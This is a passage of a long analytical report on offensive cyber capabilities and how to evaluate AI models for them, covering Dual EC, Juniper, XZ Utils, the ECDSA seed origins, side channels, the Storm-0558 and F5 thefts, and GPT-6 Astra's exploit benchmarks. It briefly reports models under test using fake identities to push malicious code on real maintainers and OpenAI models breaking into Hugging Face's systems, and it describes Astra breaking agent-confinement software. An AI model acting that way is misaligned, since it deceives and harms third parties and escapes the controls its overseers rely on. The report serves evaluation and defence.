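Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace the algorithm to the NSA in *Dual EC*, although they found no document from the time of its adoption that named the agency as its source. The algorithm appeared in a 2004 draft from ANSI, a private American standards body. That October John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees whom the later standard lists as authors, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key", which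 is the secret that opens the backdoor. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not seen the significance at the time.

There were other warnings. Two researchers at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Kelsey later said that Ferguson reported it to ANSI that year. In the spring of 2006, academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. The obvious fix, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor, but NIST published the standard that June without fixing the bias. The international standards body ISO had already adopted Dual EC in 2005, after the US delegation objected to the whole of ISO's draft and supplied a 153-page replacement.

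NIST kept the algorithm after the 2007 announcement because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, although outside cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. The security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and announced the following April that it would remove it from its recommendations.

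The evidence of intent is strong but indirect. Nobody outside the NSA has seen d, and no public case shows the agency using it against a target. If the NSA did hold d, the advantage could pass both of Irregular's tests, although each product's exposure would still depend on how it used the generator. The mathematics was easier than getting the algorithm standardised and used, which took influence in three standards bodies and, if Reuters was right, money. An AI model that could devise an equally good backdoor would therefore supply only a small part of the operation.

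### Juniper's replaced lock

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Organisations used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections between offices or to remote staff. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two separate weaknesses. One was a conventional backdoor in the password check, which let intruders log in as administrators. The other was a change to Q, a constant used by the Dual EC random number generator in ScreenOS.

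Juniper had built Dual EC into ScreenOS in 2008 with its own Q instead of the NSA's. It said in 2013 that this was safe because the device used Dual EC only to feed a second, unrelated generator, so no raw output ever left the machine. But two routines in the code shared a counter, and the first left it at its final value, so the loop that should have run the second generator never ran. The device sent out raw Dual EC output instead. Green's blog post *on juniper backdoor* (2015) points out that a tiny bug leaking about 30 bytes of that output would be enough to defeat Juniper's precaution.

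Other changes in the same 2008 release made an attack easier. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, compared dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that Juniper had lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, and the researchers know of no security benefit from the longer nonces. ScreenOS also began to generate nonces in advance, often before the key for the same connection. That order helps an attacker, because someone who recovers the generator's state can calculate later outputs but not earlier ones. The researchers confirmed that the attack works by installing their own Q on a real NetScreen device and decrypting a VPN session using only that session's traffic. Nobody has established publicly whether Juniper's engineers made these changes by accident.

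The intruders only had to replace a few constants, including Juniper's original Q. Anyone who held a key to the original Q could no longer use it, and the intruders now had a key that worked. They could then read recorded VPN traffic without touching the device again. Checkoway and colleagues see this as a warning about proposals to give police a key to encrypted data. Critics of these proposals usually worry that someone will steal the key, but the Juniper intruders changed the system so that their own key would work.

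For the same reason, a planted weakness is an unreliable advantage. Its maker may work for years to get it into products, and another attacker may then take it over without doing that work. The intruders had to alter Juniper's code unnoticed, but they didn't have to design a backdoor or persuade a standards committee to accept one.

### XZ Utils and the value of trust

Few attackers can influence a standards committee, but a single volunteer may maintain a program that runs on millions of computers. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful corrections. Other accounts, probably fake, later complained that the project moved too slowly and urged Collin to share control, which he eventually did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version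 with hidden code that would let its author run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took roughly half a second longer than they should. By then the code had reached test versions of several Linux distributions. It had not reached the stable versions that most servers run, though it might have if the delay had been too short to notice.

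The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so like Dual EC it was built to exclude rivals. Dual EC's author relied on the authority of a government agency, while Jia Tan earned trust through more than two years of real maintenance work. Irregular would classify the operation as a supply-chain attack, which it treats as a domain, but the trusted identity that made it possible looks a lot like a cyber-strength. Few attackers have the patience to build such an identity, and it is hard to replace once exposed. An AI system that could maintain many helpful identities at once would make that patience less rare and an exposed identity easier to replace.

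Models have already tried a crude version of this. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that in July 2026 models under test at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainers to approve it. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In an operation like the one against XZ, however, pressuring maintainers is quicker than earning their trust, and a maintainer has much less reason to trust a stranger than a colleague of two years.

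### Where the curve seeds came from

AI can also help people check whether a standard contains a backdoor. The clearest example so far concerns the elliptic curves used in ECDSA, a common digital signature method that NIST adopted in 2000. The standard defines each curve partly by a number called a seed, which a hash function turns into one of the curve's coefficients, so a designer cannot choose that coefficient directly.

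They can, however, try many seeds. Suppose an agency secretly knew how to break one curve in a million. It could generate about a million seeds, keep one that gave a weak curve, and present it as random. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that how much effort this sabotage takes depends on what the public demands before it accepts a curve.

The NSA supplied NIST with the seeds for its elliptic curves without saying where they came from. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, had hashed a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Solinas could not remember the wording, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 to anyone who could crack the hashes, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.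 Inc. Russia reports that the researcher Steve Weis requested official documents in 2018, but NIST had none and the NSA stopped replying.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) reported that the story was wrong and that the seeds came from "just timestamps". An employee had asked an internal research model how the seeds arose, without mentioning the joke sentence, and the model found the answer in less than half an hour.

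Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random-number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to compare 34 variants with the published seeds. In several seeds the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a typical sign of lrand48, a generator in the C programming language's standard libraries. The chance of a coincidence was one in 5,810, which justified a closer look but did not settle the question. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from the surviving bits and ran it backwards to find the starting values, which were dates and times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most used curves today, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

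The model recovered lrand48's state from its output, roughly as the holder of d can do with Dual EC. Doing this to lrand48 takes no secret number, because the generator was never meant for cryptography. Recovering the state is harmless here, since a curve's seed is public anyway.

The result is easy to check. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of the seeds and that Anthropic has published its code. Valsorda confirmed the solution, and the $36,864 prize goes to the charity behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates. People competing for the prize had been invited to guess sentences, so the model may have benefited from having no information about what everyone else was looking for.

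Even so, the discovery does not rule out manipulation. A saboteur could have run the same program with different starting times until it produced a weak curve, and the year in question contains over 30 million seconds. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* adds that the program passed over some candidate curves that look valid, for unknown reasons, and that another seed remains unexplained. Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. This seems right, because sabotage would also require a class of weak curves that outside mathematicians have failed to find in more than 25 years. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn’t discovered* goes too far, though, when it reports that the curves have no weaknesses. A seed's origin is evidence about the intentions of the person who chose it, but the curve could still have a flaw that nobody knew about.

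A similar investigation could not have ruled out a backdoor in Dual EC. A model reading the draft in 2004 could have warned, as several people did soon afterwards, that someone might hold d, but calculating d would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. A warning also only helps if the standards body acts on it, and NIST failed to do so for years.

### Reading a screen from its emissions

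An attacker can eavesdrop on hardware without a seat on a standards committee or access to code. Any wire that carries a changing current gives off radio waves, and if the current carries information, the waves may carry it too. Soviet technicians hid transmitters in the US embassy's IBM typewriters, but equipment can also leak information without being modified. Governments have known this since the Second World War and studied it in secret, with the Americans using the code name TEMPEST.

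Wim van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratory of the Dutch postal and telephone company, made the problem public in 1985. Computer screens then drew each picture line by line with an electron beam, and the signal controlling the beam's brightness leaked out as radio waves. The leak resembled a television signal, so van Eck could pick it up with an ordinary television, a directional antenna and an amplifier. It lacked the timing pulses that tell a television where each line starts, so he added a simple circuit to supply them. He reported that the method worked at several hundred metres.

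Digital displays made it harder to recover a screen's image from its stray radio signals. An HDMI cable, the usual link between a computer and a monitor, turns each 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit pattern, so two almost identical shades can produce quite different signals. Older methods recover only a smeared image from such a cable. *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024), by a team at Uruguay's University of the Republic, used a neural network to reconstruct the picture from the smeared signal. The team calculated what the cable should emit, so they could simulate training examples instead of recording them all with an antenna. Their system cut the share of wrongly read characters by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier software, to about 30%.

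An attacker who misreads three characters in ten can still get the gist of an email, but can't reliably read a password. If errors are independent, the chance of reading a 12-character password correctly is 0.7 to the power of 12, or about 1.4%. A password that stays on the screen gives the attacker more than one chance to read it, but most programs hide passwords behind dots.

Attackers can work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. In 2023, Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad trained a neural network to do this for a laptop, using recordings of 36 keys pressed 25 times each. The network identified 95% of keystrokes recorded by a phone next to the laptop and 93% of those recorded over a Zoom call. If errors are independent, these rates would give a complete 12-character password about 54% and 42% of the time. Accuracy would be lower in real conditions, because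 the researchers trained and tested on the same laptop and pressed one key at a time, whereas people type quickly and use many different keyboards.

The method lost two points of accuracy over Zoom, but that matters less than the fact that an attacker can work from call recordings. Van Eck had to be within a few hundred metres of his target. An attacker using recordings does not have to travel, so the method could begin to meet the scale test.

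*Mic-E-Mouse*, a 2025 paper from the University of California, Irvine, used the optical sensor of a high-quality computer mouse to recover speech from the tiny vibrations that a voice causes in a desk. An ordinary program can read the sensor without special permission, so the attacker doesn't need to place any equipment nearby. The method recognised about 42% to 61% of speech under controlled conditions, which makes it far less reliable than a microphone. *Sound of Interference*, also from 2025, does require a nearby radio receiver. It picked up radio emissions from the digital microphones in laptops and recognised spoken digits with up to 94% accuracy at distances of up to two metres.

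In all of these projects, people found the leak and AI only cleaned up the signal. Irregular counts only the "development or knowledge of novel physical techniques" as cyber-strength, and people still did that part. The signal processing may be getting easier for amateurs, though. In the 2026 curve-seed work, a general-purpose model chose its own method to reconstruct hidden data from fragments. A radio recording is much noisier than a published seed, so this is only a hint of what such a model could do with a recording.

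### What an evaluation could measure

Most AI evaluations give a model a computer, a goal and a few hours or days. But backdooring a standard takes years and depends on how committees and maintainers behave, and eavesdropping on emissions requires someone to carry an antenna near the target. SOLVE+, Irregular's scheme for scoring difficulty, leaves out such physical work, although the FrontierCyber evaluation includes physical devices.

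Ordinary tests could measure parts of both capabilities. An evaluator could give a model a set of new cryptographic designs, some sound and some with a planted weakness, and count the weaknesses it finds and the sound designs it wrongly flags. The designs would have to be unpublished, because a model's training data will include discussions of Dual EC. A reverse test, closer to what an attacker would want, would have the model plant a weakness itself and give experienced cryptographers six and a half weeks to find it, the time NIST allowed for comments on its 2005 draft. If reviewers regularly missed the weakness, that would be a warning sign, even though the test leaves out the work of getting the design adopted.

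Trust is harder to simulate. A model could spend several weeks trying to win the confidence of people playing the maintainers of an invented software project, but the players would know they were in an experiment, which might make them more or less suspicious than a tired volunteer maintainer. Testing on real maintainers is not acceptable, because they have not agreed to take part and a successful attack could reach their users.

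Emissions are easier to test because one team's recordings can be reused for every later model. The evaluator would give the model raw antenna or microphone data and measure the percentage of characters it gets wrong in the recovered text. On the same kind of signal, the error rate to beat would be *Deep-TEMPEST*'s 30%. Recordings from equipment that appears in no published study would show whether the model can adapt a method or only repeat one. Testing for new techniques would cost more, because the model would have to propose a leak that nobody has described, and a laboratory would then have to build the equipment and check whether the signal is there.

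## Privileged access to source code, signing keys and restricted AI models

An attacker who steals a genuine signing key does not need the mathematical skill of Flame's makers. Stolen source code, stolen notes on unpatched flaws and access to an AI model that its developer keeps from the public can also save an attacker a great deal of work. Official reports describe two large thefts of this kind, one from Microsoft and one from the network equipment maker F5.

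### Storm-0558 and a key from 2016

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major incidents for the US government, reconstructs the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

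The group Storm-0558 forged login tokens using a Microsoft signing key from 2016. When someone logs in to a cloud mail service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a short signed statement of their identity. The mail service checks the signature and lets them in, so anyone with the signing key can write a token in another user's name and skip the login. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this, and later that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to warn staff that a key was too old.

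The key was for consumer accounts and should not have opened government or business mail. But Microsoft had started to publish the valid keys for both kinds of account in one list, without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart, so the mail service accepted the consumer key for any account. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together let the group read "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

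This advantage passes both of Irregular's tests. Strong passwords and prompt patching could not protect a customer, because the weakness was in Microsoft's own systems. The attackers needed little more than another token to reach each further victim. They still chose only a few organisations, which makes sense for spies because every extra mailbox increases the risk of discovery. The State Department discovered them through an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. When Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (sending deceptive messages), a method that ordinary criminals also use.

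Access replaced only some of the skill the attack required. The FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA considered the group highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems. The group had to obtain the key and discover, perhaps by trial and error, that it worked on business accounts. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen, including the use of a quantum computer, and had not found the answer when the Board finished its review. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 and searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion was connected to the later attack but has no specific evidence.

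### The F5 breach

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that large organisations place in front of their applications to distribute traffic and control access. The company learned of an intruder in August 2025 and announced the breach on 15 October. According to CyberScoop's *F5 asserts limited impact from prolonged nation-state attack on its systems*, the attackers took parts of BIG-IP's source code, some customers' configuration data, and information on 44 undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was working on. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the attackers had links to China and had been in the network for at least a year.

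The notes on vulnerabilities were useful immediately, because attackers could see where the flaws were and no customer could yet install a patch. They became much less useful once customers had updated. Source code takes more work to exploit, since the attacker still has to find the flaws, but F5 cannot revoke it the way Microsoft revoked the key. In an emergency directive quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), CISA warned that the code could give the attackers a "technical advantage" and help them find zero-days.

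A week after the announcement, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported that the company knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely, had seen nobody exploit the stolen vulnerabilities, and had found no tampering with its software. Two firms that F5 hired found no critical flaws in the source code.

F5 initially underrated one of the flaws it disclosed on 15 October. The flaw seemed only to let an attacker disrupt the product, but in March 2026 F5 found that it let an attacker run code remotely, and raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10. Attackers were already exploiting it. The October patch fixed the flaw, but ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reports that more than 14,000 vulnerable systems were still on the internet that April. F5 had said that the October updates fixed flaws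 described in the stolen files, so the thieves may have had advance notice of this one, though that link remains unproven.

The F5 theft could pass the scale test because BIG-IP is widely used. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted over 600,000 internet-facing machines behind it, and one good exploit might work against many of them. Before October, the stolen notes could also have helped against customers who had installed every patch, if any of the 44 flaws could get an attacker in. But when the breach was announced, the British NCSC's alert *Confirmed compromise of F5 network* reported no sign that it had affected customers' networks. The F5 thieves still had to turn what they took into working attacks, whereas Storm-0558's key had opened mailboxes at once.

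### What source code is worth to an AI model

An AI model could do much of that work. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview by XBOW, which sells offensive security testing. XBOW took open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities and gave each model up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to find a flaw and prove it was exploitable. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer.

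Together, the two figures show that Mythos Preview, the newer model, gained more from source code than Opus 4.6 did, although each figure compares one model with the other and neither measures the value of source code directly. For example, if Opus 4.6 missed 20 flaws in 100 without the source and 10 with it, Mythos Preview would miss 11.6 without it and 4.5 with it. The source would then cut misses by 50% for Opus 4.6 and by 61% for Mythos Preview. Whatever the real starting numbers are, the share of misses that remains after a model gets the source is about 22% smaller for Mythos Preview. If later models continue this pattern, code stolen years ago will become more useful to the thieves, as long as the product still contains it.

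XBOW also tested the models without the source code and, separately, without the running website. Every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code, yet the models did worse without the website than without the source. A running site lets a model check whether a suspected flaw is real and reveals configuration mistakes that are not in the code. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result, because its product gives models controlled access to live sites. The result may also understate the value of source code, because the applications were open source and their code could have been in the models' training data.

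Eleven experts at the security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview for a month. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* calls access to source code the defender's "asymmetric advantage", but warns that anyone who steals the code can search it for vulnerabilities in the same way. This is plausible, but Tenable gives no figures comparing the model's performance with and without the source code.

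### Finding flaws without the source

Companies that keep their source code private usually sell their programs as compiled binaries. Compiling turns the source into long sequences of simple machine instructions and discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. Reverse engineers study the binary to try to figure out how the program works. The better AI models become at reverse engineering, the less an attacker gains by stealing the source, since the binary is often easy to obtain.

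Skill with source code does not automatically transfer to binaries. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares people and AI agents on the same binaries, cites earlier studies of vulnerability analysis that found no direct transfer. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models did much worse in the stages of a simulated attack that needed reverse engineering (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

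Newer models are considerably better. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find flaws in twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no source code or hints about where to look, but they had a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and a debugger, which shows what the kernel is doing as it runs. For each flaw, the agent had to write a program that crashed the kernel and explain the cause. An automated judge repeated every crash on fresh virtual machines, then used a language model to reject wrong explanations and duplicates.

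Across 204 attempts, seven models studied one version of Windows and found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version released nine months later. The models cost $53,500 to run, or about $370 for each of these flaws. However, the benchmark also counts flaws that can only crash the machine, and crashing a computer is much easier than taking control of it. The results show that models can find unknown flaws in closed software cheaply, but not how much a working exploit would cost.

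Kim and colleagues also measured how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol depended on the information it had. It found 37% fewer flaws without symbols, the labels that identify functions in the binary, and 67% fewer without the disassembler, a free tool that any attacker can download. The full Windows source would reveal far more than symbols do, but Microsoft keeps it private, so the experiment could not measure the effect of having it.

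Better reverse engineering would reduce the value of the F5 theft more than that of the Microsoft key. Attackers can get hold of a BIG-IP binary, so if a model could read binaries as well as it reads source code, F5's stolen code would give them much less of an advantage. Exchange Online runs on Microsoft's own servers, so outsiders have no binary to study. A well-guarded signing key does not appear in the product, so even perfect reverse engineering would not reveal it.

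### AI models that only some people can use

A company can gain a similar advantage from an AI model that its rivals cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave large US firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to the Mythos Preview model for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations. It did not offer the model to the public or to independent security researchers, and its existing rules excluded companies controlled from China or Russia.

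This is an example of differential access, the policy of giving defenders powerful tools earlier or on better terms than everyone else. Its supporters reason that a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to fix the flaws. With an open release, attackers can start using the model on the first day. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, defenders lose the chance to prepare before someone else builds or steals a similar one. A staged release gives defenders a head start, and the developer can set tighter limits for more dangerous models. Deciding whom to trust is difficult. Hospitals, schools and small firms often have weak defences, but they are the least likely to qualify for early access or to have staff who can use the model well.

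*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. In a comparison with large non-Chinese firms, however, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If firms disclose 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share halves even though attackers are no worse off. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that Glasswing held them back. Anthropic also chose the firms, and a published fix does not protect users until they install it.

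Defenders cannot count on keeping access to restricted AI models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A restricted model gives its users a large advantage only if public models cannot do the same work. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing exploits, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Sceptics think the practical difference is smaller. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews their arguments, including a demonstration by the company AISLE that cheaper models can identify the same bugs. But recognising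 a bug that someone else has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program. XBOW's cost comparison supports the sceptics better, since Ziegler concludes that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often a better choice than running Mythos Preview briefly.

### How long a restricted model stays ahead

Restricting a model gains time until an open-weight model catches up. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

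The institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matched and counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months. The institute puts less weight on the second estimate because it rests on very few scenarios. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The institute had not tuned the open-weight models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated their best performance. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI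 in vulnerability research, cites a later estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the lag at six to seven months.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones on the hardest tasks than on ordinary ones. In July 2026 the British institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In the Windows study, the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 flaws each, against 25 to 116 for the closed ones. Evaluators can't measure the delay on a task until an open-weight model succeeds at it, so an average lag of a few months may leave out the skills that matter most against hardened targets.

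Cost matters too, because attackers can make more attempts with a cheaper model. In the institute's network simulation, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate, but only on tasks the model can sometimes complete.

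### Testing with and without the privileged material

An evaluator can measure the value of access by giving a model the same task with and without the privileged material, then comparing its success rate and the cost per success. For source code, one group of attempts would start from the binary alone and another from the binary and its source. Further groups could add internal documentation or notes on suspected bugs. To measure the value of access to a restricted model, the evaluator would keep the material the same and change the model.

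Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts without the source code and 25 of 50 with it, and every attempt costs $100. Each success costs an average of $500 without the code and $200 with it. For the scale test, this means an attacker with the code could break into two and a half times as many such targets for the same money. For the hardened-target test, the evaluator would count the targets that the model can break into with the code but can't break into without it, even when the attempts without it get a much larger budget.

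The programs should be private ones whose owners have agreed to the test, because a model may remember the source of public software. The evaluator also needs many attempts at each task. Tenable saw the number of findings vary by as much as 30% between runs with identical instructions, so an evaluator who did only one run with the source and one without could mistake that variation for an effect of the source. If the group without source code has a bad disassembler, the source will also look more valuable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluations can miss what a model is capable of, and that outsiders have reportedly got more out of some models by adding better supporting software.

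The comparison leaves out the effort of getting the material, which for F5's thieves included at least a year inside the company's network. It is also of little use for evaluating signing keys, since anyone with the right key can easily gain access. A better test would give the model a mock cloud service and a signing key meant for a different type of account, then check whether the model discovers that the service accepts the key anyway. Storm-0558 had to make that discovery before it could use its stolen key to read the State Department's email.

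## Zero-days on real systems and the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

An attacker who can find new flaws in well-defended software has less need for stolen keys or documents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could find such flaws, and rated it Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's rules. Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

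### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities that the company measures and the safeguards it must have at each level. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks.

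OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

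Both routes to Critical depend on hardened targets, so the level is close to Irregular's hardened-target test, while High is closer to the scale test. Much of the difference between the two levels depends on OpenAI's judgement of what "reasonably" means. The rating of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows roughly where the company drew the line. OpenAI rated Sol High because it could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own.

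### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the day before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training. That summer, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

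OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical, and by 1 September it had confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. The company released Astra two days later, after training it to refuse more harmful requests, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. OpenAI's published exploit results come from a less restricted version than the public one.

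### The exploit benchmarks

OpenAI's evidence begins with ExploitBench, the exploit-development benchmark on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2. It tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's engine for web programs. For each, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and its patch. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

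Astra gets five attempts at each vulnerability, and one complete success earns full marks, so its perfect score does not mean that it succeeded every time. If every vulnerability were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in only 56% of its attempts would have an even chance of scoring 100%. Memory also helped in one task, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw published in 2024, and exploited that instead.

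OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra managed to run code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. The zero-days are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra cannot have read about flaws that nobody had reported. But an attacker who takes over V8 usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer, because browsers normally run web code in a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the system.

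ExploitGym is larger, with 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and it gives no credit for partial progress. An exploit must also use the assigned flaw, so Astra's substitution in ExploitBench would have counted as a failure. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 binaries compiled from 19 privately written programs, which no model can have seen in training. With four tries at each binary, Astra fully solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. Many of the binaries are variants of the same program, so the test is less varied than one with 262 unrelated binaries, and its programs may be simpler than a product like BIG-IP. Even so, Astra's score leaves almost no room for the benchmark to measure further progress.

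OpenAI also tested whether Astra could break software of the kind that confines AI agents and processes files for them. Astra received the source code of 22 targets modelled on systems OpenAI uses internally. It broke 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, because further layers of protection surround them.

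### The browser and the kernel

The most important evidence for the Critical rating comes from longer tests on widely used products. People who use AI to look for flaws usually suggest where it should look and stop it from wasting time on dead ends, but OpenAI's experts were allowed only to give Astra a goal, supervise it for safety and check its results. The model had the target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and it could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

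One target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several new flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several new flaws and used them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would need access to the machine before using this exploit. The browser attack doesn't require prior access, which makes it more valuable. While it stayed secret, it would work even against careful users who had installed every update, and the attacker could reuse it against anyone with the same browser version whom they could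 persuade to open the file.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products and has not named the products. Withholding the names is sensible while users may still be unprotected, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well defended the two targets were.

### How FrontierCyber works

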